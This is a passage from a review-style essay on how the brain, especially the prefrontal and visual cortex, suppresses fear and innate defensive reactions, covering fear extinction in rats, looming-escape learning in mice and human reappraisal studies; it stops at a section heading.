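A cue might also affect immunity without ever being paired with a drug. In *Neural anticipation of virtual infection triggers an immune response*, Trabanelli, Akselrod and colleagues (2025) showed people virtual faces that seemed to approach them. After a first session with neutral faces, one group of 15 saw faces with clear signs of infection, another saw fearful faces and a third saw neutral faces again. A fourth group got a flu vaccine instead of the virtual reality. The researchers compared blood samples taken about two hours apart.

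Innate lymphoid cells respond early to infection. In both the infectious-face and vaccine groups, one type of these cells became rarer in the blood, two types became more common, and the cells showed more signs of activation than in the neutral group. Natural killer cells, another early defence, did not change. The difference between infectious and neutral faces appeared again in 32 new participants.

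The replication makes it fairly likely that the faces changed which immune cells were in the blood. The resemblance to vaccination is less informative, because two hours is very early in a vaccine response. Some cells may simply have moved from the blood into the tissues, as the researchers suggest, and nobody tested whether the change protects against infection. The fearful faces were a useful control for general alarm, but Trabanelli and colleagues recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

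How the brain produced the change is still uncertain. Scans of other volunteers showed altered connections between the cortex and hypothalamus when infectious faces were still far away. But simple analyses showed no clear relation between stress hormones and immune activation. A small neural network that combined hormones with other signalling molecules explained 71% of the variation in activation. That model is flexible and was tested on only 30 people, so it may not work in a new sample. An *Addendum* (2026) acknowledges earlier studies of disease cues, some of which found similar immune changes after control images.

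The participants presumably knew that a virtual face could not infect them, so their immune response probably did not result from an explicit belief that it could. The experiment can't show whether they reacted to an innate sign of disease or to one they had learned from years of seeing sick people.

### Training the reward system before a vaccine

Nitzan Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues (2026) tried to influence immunity through the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region involved in reward and motivation. They used neurofeedback, in which people in a brain scanner see their own brain activity and try out thoughts that might change it. One group of 34 people practised raising activity in the reward system (Scientific American, *Brain training may boost immune response to vaccines*). Another 34 trained with feedback from other brain regions, and 17 had no training (The Mental Elf).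 Everyone then received a hepatitis B vaccine.

People who kept their VTA more active had a larger rise in antibodies over the next four weeks. They also tended to use thoughts involving positive expectations. But Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026) notes that antibody levels did not differ significantly between the training groups.

The comparison between groups is a better test of cause than the link with VTA activity, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random but could not do the same for how active each person's VTA became. Someone who is healthier or sleeps better might both control the VTA more easily and respond better to a vaccine. Scientific American suggests that the reward training may not have produced a difference between groups because some people mainly activated the nucleus accumbens, another reward region, which showed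 no link with antibodies. A new trial could test this by training the VTA alone.

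## How the prefrontal cortex suppresses learned fear

A learned immune response fades after repeated exposure to the taste without the drug. Similarly, a rat that has learned to fear a tone loses most of its fear after hearing the tone repeatedly without a shock. Neuroscientists have studied this loss of fear closely, partly because exposure therapy for phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relies on it. Much of their work concerns the infralimbic cortex, a small area on the inner surface of a rodent's frontal lobe, and its approximate human counterpart, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

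### Why an extinguished fear comes back

In a typical fear conditioning experiment, a rat hears a 30-second tone that ends with a half-second shock to the feet. After about five of these pairings, it freezes for most of each tone, making no movement except to breathe. To produce extinction, the experimenter then plays the tone about 20 times without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing.

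In *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory*, Plas, Tuna and colleagues (2024) describe several ways in which a rat's fear of the tone can return after extinction without another pairing of tone and shock, which suggests that the rat has not forgotten that the tone predicts a shock. In spontaneous recovery, the fear returns with time. In reinstatement, it returns after the rat gets a shock without the tone. In renewal, it returns when the rat hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened. Milad and Quirk (2012) credit the work on reinstatement to Rescorla and Heth (1975) and the work on renewal to Mark Bouton and a colleague (1983).

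Suppose a rat hears a tone paired with shocks in box A, then undergoes extinction in box B, where the tone plays without shocks. Afterwards it barely freezes to the tone in B, but it freezes again in A and also in box C, which it has never seen before. The result in C is the most informative because the rat has never been shocked there, so the box itself shouldn't be frightening. The rat must still remember that the tone predicts a shock. During extinction it probably learned something closer to "the tone is safe in box B".

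Plas and colleagues conclude that extinction creates a separate memory that competes with the fear memory. The new memory depends heavily on where the animal is, which helps explain why patients relapse. Someone who loses their fear of dogs in a therapist's office may be afraid of them again in a park.

Extinction may sometimes change the original memory too. Recalling a memory seems to make it easier to alter for a few hours, and some researchers have tried extinction during that time to weaken the fear permanently. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Fear Memory is Updated* that results have been mixed.

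### From the infralimbic cortex to the midbrain

Signals about the tone and the shock meet in the basolateral amygdala, where conditioning strengthens the response to the tone. The basolateral amygdala then activates the central amygdala, which projects to the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of its brainstem targets, the periaqueductal gray (PAG), produces freezing.

The infralimbic cortex can interrupt this sequence inside the amygdala. It sends axons to the basolateral part and to the intercalated cells, small clusters of inhibitory neurons that inhibit the central amygdala. When the cortex excites these cells, the central amygdala becomes less active and sends a weaker freezing signal to the PAG. Milad and Quirk (2002) favoured this route partly because intercalated cells can keep firing for tens of seconds after a brief input. A short burst from the cortex could therefore reduce freezing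 throughout a long tone.

Later experiments, including those in *Fear extinction requires infralimbic cortex projections to the basolateral amygdala* (Bloodgood, Sugam and colleagues, 2018), support a role for the connection to the basolateral amygdala. At least one other route runs through the nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. In *Prefrontal projections to the thalamic nucleus reuniens mediate fear extinction* (Ramanathan, Jin and colleagues, 2018), silencing the prefrontal input to this nucleus made rats worse at suppressing an extinguished fear.

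The hippocampus, which encodes places, helps explain renewal. Some of its neurons excite inhibitory cells in the infralimbic cortex, and these quieten the cells that send signals to the amygdala. Plas and colleagues report that activating this connection brought fear back even in the box where extinction had happened, while silencing it reduced renewal in other places. The hippocampus therefore seems to weaken the cortex's suppression of fear in an unfamiliar place.

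The prelimbic cortex appears to do the opposite of the infralimbic cortex and promote fear. Giustino and Maren (2015) examine this division critically in *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in the Conditioning and Extinction of Fear*. The two areas lie next to each other, so a drug or lesion that spreads a little too far could hide or reverse an effect.

### Damage, recordings and stimulation

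Quirk, Russo and colleagues (2000), in *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in the Recovery of Extinguished Fear*, damaged this part of the cortex in rats before training. The rats learned to fear a tone normally and lost their fear normally during 15 tones without shock. The next day, rats that had undergone sham surgery recovered only 27% of their original freezing, but the 11 rats with most of the infralimbic cortex destroyed recovered 86%, about the same as rats that had no extinction training (89%). Six rats whose lesions spared the rear of the infralimbic cortex recovered only 20%.

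Rats can therefore stop freezing within a session without this region, but damage to it prevents most of the benefit from lasting until the next day. The damaged rats extinguished faster the second time, so some of the extinction memory remained. *Delayed Recall of Fear Extinction in Rats With Lesions* describes a follow-up that added five days of reminders to test whether such rats could still retrieve it. An earlier lesion experiment, by Gewirtz and colleagues (1997), had found no effect on extinction. Quirk and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the lesions had destroyed different amounts of the infralimbic cortex.

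Milad and Quirk then recorded from 31 infralimbic neurons in 12 rats. On the first day the neurons did not respond to the tone, even though freezing rose to 75% during conditioning and fell to 10% during extinction. The next day they responded within 0.4 seconds of the start of the tone. The more a rat's neurons increased their response, the less its freezing recovered (correlation −0.73). Neurons in the prelimbic cortex showed no such change.

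To test whether this activity could reduce freezing, the researchers imitated it in rats that had been through conditioning but not extinction. They stimulated the infralimbic cortex electrically for 0.3 seconds just after each tone began. These rats froze for an average of 28% of the tone, compared with 70% for unstimulated rats and 73% for rats stimulated between tones. Because stimulation between tones did not reduce freezing, the stimulation had not simply made the rats restless. It was probably not pleasant either, because other rats soon stopped pressing a bar that delivered it.

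An electric current also excites axons that come from other brain regions. *Freezing response-independent facilitation of fear extinction memory in the prefrontal cortex* points out that some of them come from the basolateral amygdala, so part of the effect may have started outside the cortex.

### Learning to be unafraid, or remembering it

Newer methods avoid this problem by making chosen neurons sensitive to light. Do-Monte, Manzano-Nieves and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the role of infralimbic cortex in fear extinction with optogenetics*, used light to switch excitatory infralimbic neurons on or off during the tones. When they silenced the neurons during extinction, freezing still fell in that session, but the rats froze more the next day. Activating the neurons during extinction reduced freezing both immediately and the next day. But silencing them during a test a day or a week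 after extinction made no difference.

This is almost the reverse of what the recordings seemed to show. The neurons had responded to the tone during recall, when Do-Monte and colleagues found them unnecessary, but not during extinction, when they mattered. The two results are compatible because neurons can respond to a tone without being essential to the behaviour, and their background firing could support learning even if the tone doesn't change it. Do-Monte and colleagues suggest that the infralimbic cortex helps to store the extinction memory in other regions, which can then suppress fear without the infralimbic cortex.

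Plas and colleagues disagree about recall, citing an experiment in which silencing the infralimbic cortex during the test made mice freeze more. They suspect that Do-Monte's tests had too few tones. Rats often freeze at the first few tones anyway because of spontaneous recovery, which could hide any further increase.

Lingawi, Chieng and colleagues (2026) suggest a different explanation in *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories*. Silencing all types of infralimbic neuron disrupted recall, whereas silencing only the excitatory ones, as Do-Monte did, had no effect, so recall may also depend on the region's inhibitory neurons. The evidence that the infralimbic cortex helps form a lasting extinction memory is more consistent than the evidence that it must be active each time the animal recalls it.

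### What the animal has already learned

In *Pharmacological stimulation of infralimbic cortex after fear conditioning facilitates subsequent fear extinction*, Bayer, Hassell and colleagues (2024) infused picrotoxin, which makes neurons more active by blocking inhibition, into the infralimbic cortex of rats immediately, one day or 13 days after conditioning. The drug had worn off by the extinction session. Treated rats froze as much as control rats at the first tone, so they had not forgotten the shocks, but they froze less over the whole session.

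In three of the four experiments they also froze less the next day. In the fourth, picrotoxin reduced freezing during extinction but not the next day, and it had no effect if the researchers had blocked protein synthesis in the infralimbic cortex just after conditioning.

Bayer and colleagues propose that while an animal learns to fear a tone, its infralimbic cortex forms a second memory that later helps suppress that fear. They admit this is speculative. Picrotoxin might instead have disrupted a fear-promoting memory in the same region.

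Lingawi and colleagues tested more directly whether stimulation depends on an existing memory. All their rats learned to fear a tone, and about half then went through extinction. After more shocks had restored the fear, all the rats had a short extinction session of eight tones, with or without light stimulation of the infralimbic cortex. Stimulation greatly reduced freezing during that session in both groups, but the reduction lasted until the next day only in the rats that had been through extinction before.

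Other experiments replaced the earlier extinction with backward conditioning, in which the shock comes first and the tone starts five seconds later. The tone then signals that the danger has passed. It reduced the rats' freezing to a light that predicted shocks, which is evidence that they had learned this. After backward conditioning, stimulation during a short extinction session again had a lasting benefit, but only if both stages used the same cue.

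Backward conditioning with food also worked. These rats had learned that the tone came after food, so it signalled that no more was coming for a while. Stimulation later helped them lose their fear of the same tone. Stimulation gave no lasting benefit to rats for which the tone had predicted food, so familiarity with the tone was not enough. The infralimbic cortex may store something like "nothing follows this tone", without recording whether the missing event was good or bad.

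This doesn't fit easily with the proposal by Bayer and colleagues. If conditioning alone creates a memory that suppresses fear, Lingawi's rats should have had one before their first extinction session, and stimulation should have strengthened it. Perhaps that memory was too weak for eight brief periods of stimulation to make a difference.

The claim that stimulation works only after earlier inhibitory learning also conflicts with older results. A reviewer of *Backward Conditioning Reveals Flexibility in Infralimbic Cortex Inhibitory Memories* noted that Do-Monte's rats benefited from stimulation during their first extinction. Milad and Quirk's stimulated rats still froze less a day later, despite having had no earlier extinction. Lingawi and colleagues stimulated every type of infralimbic neuron, while Do-Monte stimulated only excitatory ones, which may explain why their results differ. Each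 group had only 6 to 11 rats, so some of the inconsistency could also be due to chance.

Not every kind of extinction depends on the infralimbic cortex. McGregor, Nett and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction of Heroin Seeking Does Not Require the Infralimbic Cortex*, trained rats to press a lever for heroin and then stopped delivering it. For the first five days of extinction, they silenced the region for 20 seconds after each unrewarded press. These rats stopped pressing as quickly as the controls, and the two groups showed no difference in retention over a further week without silencing. Silencing the region's connections to the amygdala or the nucleus accumbens had no effect either.

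The same laboratory had found that similar silencing impaired extinction in rats trained with cocaine. The heroin experiments used a different light-sensitive protein, but recordings confirmed that it inhibited infralimbic neurons. Activity outside those 20 seconds might still matter, but the result counts against describing the infralimbic cortex as a general brake on unwanted behaviour.

### The dispute over human brain scans

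Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues (2004) looked for a similar process in people. Their volunteers learned that one coloured square could come with a mild shock, then saw the squares without shocks, and returned the next day for another test. Activity in the vmPFC was linked mainly to the test on the second day, as the rat experiments would predict. Milad, Wright and colleagues (2007), in *Recall of fear extinction in humans activates the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, also found activity there during recall, as well as in the hippocampus.

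But when Miquel Fullana and colleagues (2018) combined brain-imaging studies of extinction in healthy people, they did not find consistent vmPFC activity during extinction learning. The most consistent activity was in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, regions that usually respond to threat. Studies of recall gave a similar result overall, with consistent vmPFC activity only when researchers compared an extinguished cue with one that was still frightening.

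That exception suggests that much of the dispute comes from the choice of comparison. Most experiments compare the extinguished cue with a safe cue that never came with a shock. Suppose the vmPFC responds to safety, with a strength of 1.0 for the safe cue, 0.8 for the extinguished cue and 0.2 for a cue that still predicts a shock. The same response to the extinguished cue then gives a difference of −0.2 when compared with the safe cue, as if extinction had reduced activity, and +0.6 when compared with the cue that still predicts a shock.

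A different measure of brain activity gives some support to this explanation. *Neural Oscillatory Correlates for Conditioning and Extinction of Fear* reports more fast rhythmic activity in the vmPFC for extinguished cues than for non-extinguished ones. People who still sweated as much at the extinguished cue did not show this difference.

Other explanations are possible. Air-filled spaces near the vmPFC distort the scanner signal, and scanning is so slow that a response as brief as the one in Milad and Quirk's rats would be hard to detect. Fullana and colleagues included only studies that reported results for the whole brain. Studies that examine just the vmPFC need less evidence for a significant result, so they may have made the effect look more reliable than it is. People may also use more of the cortex than rats do, for example by consciously working out that the shocks have stopped.

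Larger samples have not yet settled the question. Joaquim Radua and colleagues (2025) pooled scans from 2,199 people, but they studied how people acquire a conditioned fear, not how they lose it. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning* (Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) again links the region to recall, this time after extinction through mental imagery. The field needs a large study that tests an extinguished cue, a cue that is still frightening and a safe cue in the same people.

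Scans can't show whether the vmPFC is necessary. Battaglia and colleagues (2020) studied eight people with damage to it on both sides. The patients could say which cue predicted the shock, and they sweated normally when the shock came, but they did not begin to sweat at the cue. Extinction is therefore difficult to test in such patients, because they have little conditioned response to lose. The result also suggests that the human vmPFC helps to produce learned fear as well as suppress it, unlike the infralimbic cortex in Quirk's rats.

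Stimulation gives more direct support for the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing fear. In *Stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex blocks the return of subcortically mediated fear responses* (2022), Szeska, Pünjer and colleagues passed a weak current through some volunteers' heads a day after extinction and gave others sham stimulation. They then exposed everyone to unpleasant events again, as in reinstatement. The current prevented the return of fear responses that depend on circuits below the cortex, but such currents spread widely, so neighbouring regions may have contributed.

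### What extinction changes

In Byrnes's model, conditioned fear is a learned prediction that drives an innate reaction. These experiments suggest that extinction mainly changes the prediction. The tone becomes less likely to trigger freezing, but the rat can still freeze, react to shocks and learn from them. In Lingawi's experiment, a few more pairings after extinction made the rats fear the tone again.

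The rat also learns something correct during extinction, since the tone no longer comes with a shock. So in extinction, ground truth corrects the learning subsystem, rather than a false belief replacing ground truth.

Milad and Quirk raised the possibility that freezing itself sends signals back to the brain that help maintain the fear, which would be harder to reconcile with the model. If so, by suppressing freezing, the cortex would also change what the animal learns. Later results make this less likely. Plas and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating prefrontal axons in the amygdala did not speed up the fall in freezing during extinction but still reduced freezing the next day. In Lingawi's rats that had not had earlier extinction training, stimulation greatly reduced freezing at the time but had no lasting benefit. Less freezing during stimulation is therefore neither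 necessary nor sufficient for better extinction.

A stronger test would be to stimulate the infralimbic cortex while the tone is still being paired with shocks. If the cortex can weaken the teaching signal, the rats should learn less fear of the tone and freeze less in a later test without stimulation. If it only blocks the command to freeze, they should freeze as much in the later test as rats that were never stimulated.

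Quirk and colleagues note that the infralimbic cortex also sends axons directly to regions of the hypothalamus and midbrain that produce fear responses, so it might be able to restrain those regions without acting through the amygdala. Experiments with tones can't easily test this because inhibiting the amygdala would be enough to explain the result. Innate threats, such as a looming shadow, are therefore more informative.

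## How the cortex teaches an animal to ignore an innate threat

A mouse will run from a dark shape that expands overhead even if it has never seen one before. Unlike a rat's learned fear of a tone, this reaction is innate, which makes it a cleaner test of whether the cortex can override instinct. Mice can learn to ignore the shape, and they need part of the cortex to learn this but not to keep ignoring the shape afterwards.

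### Running from a shadow

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. A black disc appeared above the mouse and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of its visual field in 250 milliseconds, 15 times in a row. The first time they saw the disc, most of the ten mice ran to the nest, three of them within 250 milliseconds, and the others froze. A white disc, or one that darkened without growing, did not make them run within a second.

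The circuit behind this looming response is short. The retina sends signals directly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that detects visual threats, which connects directly to the part of the periaqueductal gray (PAG) that starts an escape. The response is innate in the sense that it needs no training, but animals don't always flee when they detect a predator, as the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* points out. For example, in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues, 2022), mice that had lived alone in a large pen fled from the disc on 94% of trials, but mice that had shared the pen fled on only 58%.

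### Learning that the shadow is harmless

Lenzi and colleagues then tried to teach mice to ignore the disc. They put each mouse behind a partition, where it could neither see nor reach the shelter, and showed it 24 looming stimuli over 16 minutes. The discs were faint at first and gradually became darker against the background. After the researchers removed the partition, the 59 trained mice fled on only 6 of 177 trials, whereas untrained mice fled on 125 of 132. The trained mice did not freeze instead, and on most trials they did not react at all. Four mice tested two weeks later never fled.

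The mice had apparently learned something about the disc in particular, not about escape or the box. Since they couldn't reach the shelter during training, they might have learned that escape was hopeless rather than that the disc was harmless. But they still ran from a burst of noise on 11 of 12 trials and retreated from a live cricket about as often as untrained mice did.

### Silencing the visual cortex at different times

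Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, adapted this protocol to find out where the learning happens. They focused on the higher visual areas, regions beside the primary visual cortex that combine what an animal sees with its surroundings and past experience. In their mice, blue light activates inhibitory neurons, so shining it on a patch of cortex silences that patch.

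The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN) is a small region next to the thalamus that receives signals from both the retina and the visual cortex. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior by the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 85% of its neurons are inhibitory and that many of these project to the superior colliculus. When the team suppressed the vLGN, mice fled from faint discs on 82% of trials instead of 37%. Stimulating it abolished escape. The more active the vLGN is, therefore, the harder it is for a disc to make the mouse run.

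Mederos and colleagues silenced these regions, and the connections between them, at different times:

| What they silenced | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | Before any training | Mice fled as usual |
| Higher visual areas | During training | Mice failed to learn and still fled afterwards |
| Higher visual areas | After training | Mice still ignored the disc |
| Axons from higher visual areas to the vLGN | During training | Mice failed to learn |
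| Axons from higher visual areas to the superior colliculus | During training | Mice learned normally |
| Axons from the primary visual cortex to the vLGN | During training | Mice learned normally |
| The vLGN itself | After training | Mice fled again |

Each group had only 6 to 11 mice, but the pattern is consistent. The researchers also used a slower version of the training, in which mice could reach the shelter and took several days to stop fleeing. Silencing the higher visual areas with a drug gave the same result there.

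Silencing a mouse's visual cortex during training probably prevents learning, rather than making the disc look so different that what the mouse learns doesn't carry over to normal vision. Mice that had trained with a working cortex still ignored the disc when the researchers silenced the higher visual areas, so learning can carry over between the two conditions. Silencing only the axons that reach the vLGN also prevented learning, even though the cortex could still process the disc.

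The return of escape when the vLGN was off doesn't prove that this region stores what the mice learned, because Fratzl's experiments show that suppressing the vLGN makes even untrained mice more likely to flee. Mederos and colleagues therefore targeted only the vLGN neurons that receive input from the higher visual areas. Activating these neurons stopped six untrained mice from fleeing, and destroying them before training impaired learning. Destroying the vLGN neurons that receive input from the primary visual cortex had no effect, although there are more of these neurons.

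### How the suppression lasts

The team next recorded from vLGN neurons in nine mice as they learned. Most of the neurons that the higher visual areas excite came to respond more strongly to the disc. Running can't explain the change, because the researchers measured only the first 300 milliseconds of each response and the mice usually took well over a second to start running. The stronger response remained when the team switched off input from the cortex, so the cortex was not producing it from moment to moment.

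Mederos and colleagues propose the following sequence. Before learning, other inhibitory neurons suppress these vLGN cells. During training, signals from the retina and the cortex excite the cells together, causing them to release endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabinoids. These act on CB1 receptors at the endings of the inhibitory neurons, which from then on release less transmitter. The vLGN cells then respond more readily to the disc and inhibit the superior colliculus, so the mouse stays where it is.

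Several experiments support this. Rimonabant, the CB1 blocker that abolished some non-opioid placebo relief in people, prevented learning when infused into the vLGN before training. So did drugs that stop endocannabinoid production. Mice given a drug that activates CB1 receptors stopped fleeing for a long time without any training. In brain slices, vLGN cells received inhibitory signals less often after learning, but each signal was as strong as before. This would be expected if the endings release their transmitter less readily. Blocking endocannabinoid production did not make untrained mice flee more, so these drugs had not prevented learning simply by making mice more fearful.

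Neuroscientists usually look for memories about threats in the amygdala, hippocampus or prefrontal cortex. Alexander Heimel, who did not take part in the study, told The Transmitter that finding the change in the vLGN was "a big surprise" (*Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*).

### In what sense the cortex is a teacher

The higher visual areas are needed to produce the lasting change in the vLGN but not after it has happened. Do-Monte and colleagues found something similar in the extinction of conditioned fear, where rats needed excitatory infralimbic neurons during extinction but not in later tests. An animal's ability to suppress a reaction may therefore depend on earlier cortical activity even when the cortex no longer controls the reaction.

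The cortex's role in this learning is less clear. Its signals might convey that the disc has proved harmless, or they might only supply the extra excitation that vLGN cells need to release endocannabinoids, whether or not the disc is harmless. Researchers could test this by stimulating the cortical axons in the vLGN while untrained mice see discs paired with a shock. If the mice learned to ignore even these discs, the cortical input would be triggering the change without conveying that the disc is safe.

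### Is this just habituation?

Habituation is the decline of a response with repeated exposure to a stimulus. In its simplest form, each exposure slightly weakens the pathway from the stimulus to the response, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. The mice might have stopped fleeing for the same reason.

Lenzi and colleagues tested this by giving some mice extra exposures. Mice that went straight into training later fled on 3% of trials. Another group saw three full-contrast looming stimuli in the open arena less than 12 minutes before training, and fled from all of them. These mice later fled on 72% of trials, even though they had seen the disc more often. When the early escapes happened a day before training, mice later fled on 22% of trials.

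This rules out the idea that habituation depends only on the number of exposures, but it doesn't rule out every kind of habituation. A recent escape may leave a mouse agitated, which could temporarily cancel out the habituation. The weaker effect a day later fits that explanation. Whatever the reason, repetition often fails to teach mice to ignore a threat when they are free to flee. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) showed 52 mice a looming disc ten times each, with a nest available (*Neural circuit underlying individual differences in visual escape habituation*). Thirty-five ran every time, 16 soon began to ignore the disc on some trials, and one never responded.

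Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, showed mice the disc repeatedly on six consecutive days, after which it no longer made them freeze or shelter. They argue that this was not habituation. A single session that paired the disc with a shock made the mice freeze at it again, so they could still see it. A sudden, startling event often revives a habituated response, but a shock without the disc did not restore the fear. However, they tested the mice a day after the shock, and such a revival might have faded by then.

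The best evidence against simple fatigue is that Mederos's trained mice began to flee again as soon as light silenced the vLGN, and stopped when the light went off. If repetition had fatigued the pathway from the eye to the escape circuit, silencing the vLGN should not have restored the response so quickly.

Habituation can also involve more than fatigue. In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026) showed mice a small disc sweeping across the ceiling, which makes them freeze. After 130 sweeps in nine minutes, mice froze on 30% of trials, compared with 93% for untrained mice. But when the researchers changed the walls and floor of the box, the trained mice froze on 89% of trials, and they froze less again once returned to the original surroundings. The mice had evidently learned something about where the disc was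 harmless.

In Conway's experiment, by contrast, the mice also ignored the disc in a new box, and still did so three weeks after training in the original one. The two studies used different stimuli, and nine minutes of training may produce more limited learning than six days. It would be useful to know whether Mederos's mice start fleeing again in a new box, because a change confined to the vLGN would not obviously cause that.

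### Does the escape circuit itself change?

Mederos's experiments show a lasting change in the inhibition of the escape circuit. The circuit could still produce an escape when the researchers silenced the vLGN, but it may have become somewhat weaker. Silencing the vLGN makes escape easier in any mouse, which could have compensated for the weakening.

Conway and colleagues recorded from the circuit itself, in the deep layers of the superior colliculus and the dorsal PAG. The response to the disc there fell after six days of exposure. Stronger inhibition from the vLGN could cause this without any change in the circuit's own connections. After the disc had been paired with a shock, the mice froze again, but the response stayed low. This relearned freezing required a group of cells in the ventral hippocampus that had also been active when the mice first saw the disc. Inhibiting these cells prevented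 the relearned freezing but had no effect on the original innate reaction. So fear of the disc may depend on a different circuit after a shock than it did before training. However, a different measure of activity in the superior colliculus and PAG recovered after the pairing, so the old circuit may still have contributed.

Other brain regions change too. *A basal ganglia circuit for learning to suppress escape behaviour*, a conference poster from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, Mederos's institute, reports that dopamine signals to the tail of the striatum weakened as mice learned to ignore the disc. Artificially activating this dopamine input during training made the mice less likely to learn. Williams, Snively and colleagues (2025), in *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, found that another midbrain region responded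 less to the disc over three days. Their mice froze less and spent less time in the nest but still ran there as quickly as before, so the parts of a defensive reaction can change separately.

Recording from the superior colliculus of trained mice while silencing the vLGN could distinguish a change in the escape circuit from a change in its inhibition. If the response to the disc returned to the level seen in untrained mice with the vLGN silenced, inhibition from the vLGN would account for the whole reduction. If the response stayed lower, something else must have changed as well.

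### What this means for the two-subsystem model

Byrnes's model allows hardwired circuits to adjust their own settings. The change in the vLGN could be such an adjustment, since he does not list the vLGN among the regions that learn from scratch. But this change depends on the cortex. In the model, the steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem, and these results suggest that some training also goes the other way.

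The innate reaction is to treat every looming disc as a predator. This is wrong in the laboratory, and experience corrects it, so learning to ignore the disc doesn't replace the truth with a false belief. The correction is reversible, since one session with a shock made Conway's mice freeze at the disc again.

The suppression of escape could also limit what the mouse learns to fear. Liu and colleagues traced two routes by which the superior colliculus sends signals about the disc to the amygdala, where they could help the mouse learn what else to fear. If the vLGN quiets the superior colliculus, it may weaken both these signals and the command to run. Mice can learn to fear a tone that comes before a looming disc. To test whether the vLGN interferes with this learning, researchers could pair a new tone with the disc in mice that have learned to ignore it, and silence the vLGN in half of them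 during the pairing. If only those mice came to fear the tone, the vLGN would be blocking fear learning as well as escape.

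## Reinterpreting a situation to reduce an emotion

A mouse needs repeated exposure to learn that a looming disc is harmless, but a person upset by a picture of a bleeding man may feel better within seconds by imagining that he is an actor. Psychologists call this cognitive reappraisal: changing how one thinks about a situation to change the emotion it causes. Cognitive behavioural therapy relies on it. Reappraisal clearly lowers the distress people report, but some of the largest brain-imaging studies have found no change in the activity of the amygdala, which researchers had long thought reappraisal suppressed.

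### The standard task

*Common and distinct neural correlates of fear extinction and cognitive reappraisal* describes two forms of reappraisal. In reinterpretation, a person imagines a more hopeful story, for example that an injured man will recover. In distancing, they treat the scene as unreal or watch it as an uninvolved observer. Both keep attention on the scene, whereas distraction moves it to something else, such as mental arithmetic. Someone who hides their expression changes only their behaviour and may feel as bad as before. Mindfulness meditation also differs from reappraisal, because meditators don't try to give the cause of a feeling a new meaning.

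In *Rethinking Feelings* (2002), Ochsner, Bunge and colleagues scanned 15 people doing what became the standard task. Each person looked at a photograph for four seconds, long enough for an emotion to start. The word "Attend" or "Reappraise" then appeared beneath the photograph for another four seconds. "Attend" meant noticing their feelings without trying to change them, and "Reappraise" meant interpreting the photograph so that they no longer felt bad. About three seconds after the photograph disappeared, participants rated how negative they felt on a scale from 1 to 4.

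People rated the photographs they found most upsetting (the top third for each person) 3.48 on average when they attended to their feelings and 1.90 when they reappraised. They rated neutral photographs 1.08, so reappraisal removed about two thirds of the extra distress. Reappraisal also increased activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobe that helps people keep a goal in mind and choose between ideas.

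The evidence for a fall in amygdala activity was weaker. The fall did not reach Ochsner and colleagues' threshold for the whole brain. When they relaxed that threshold, it appeared only on the right side. A separate planned test of the right amygdala supported the result.

### Do stronger prefrontal responses bring more relief?

If the prefrontal cortex reduces distress by acting on deeper regions, people with larger prefrontal responses might show larger changes in those regions and get more relief. *Prefrontal-Subcortical Pathways Mediating Successful Emotion Regulation* (Wager, Davidson and colleagues, 2008) looked for this pattern with mediation analysis, which tests whether a third variable can account for the link between two others. Among 36 people, reappraisal reduced distress ratings for unpleasant pictures from 3.60 to 2.65.

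Wager and colleagues focused on the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC), the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. People whose vlPFC became more active during reappraisal tended to have more activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the amygdala. Relief was greater in people with more accumbens activity and smaller in those with more amygdala activity. The pathways through these two regions together accounted for about half of the variation in relief between people. The researchers concluded that the vlPFC helps produce both positive and negative interpretations, and that relief depends on the balance between them.

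More prefrontal activity went with more amygdala activity, which is not what we would expect if the prefrontal cortex inhibited the amygdala. But the association may have little to do with reappraisal. Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 datasets with 2,175 participants in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*. People with a stronger response in one part of the brain tended to have stronger responses almost everywhere, perhaps because blood vessels react differently from person to person. This tendency alone could explain why vlPFC activity correlated with activity in both of Wager's deeper regions.

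Sicorello and colleagues also found almost no relation between relief and average activity in the prefrontal and other regions usually thought to regulate emotion. The correlations were below 0.03 in 1,958 people, compared with 0.43 for the right vlPFC in Wager's much smaller sample. Wager and colleagues had chosen the vlPFC partly because it correlated with relief in their own data, and choosing a region this way tends to exaggerate its correlation.

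None of this shows that reappraisal can work without the prefrontal cortex. People need their visual cortex to read, but those with the strongest visual responses aren't necessarily the best readers. Comparing the same people with and without reappraisal is more informative. Such a comparison in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation on Pain* provides some support for the accumbens pathway. The nucleus accumbens was most active when people tried to reduce their pain by thinking about it differently. A statistical path from there through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) accounted for part of the fall in their pain ratings.

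### How a thought could reach the amygdala

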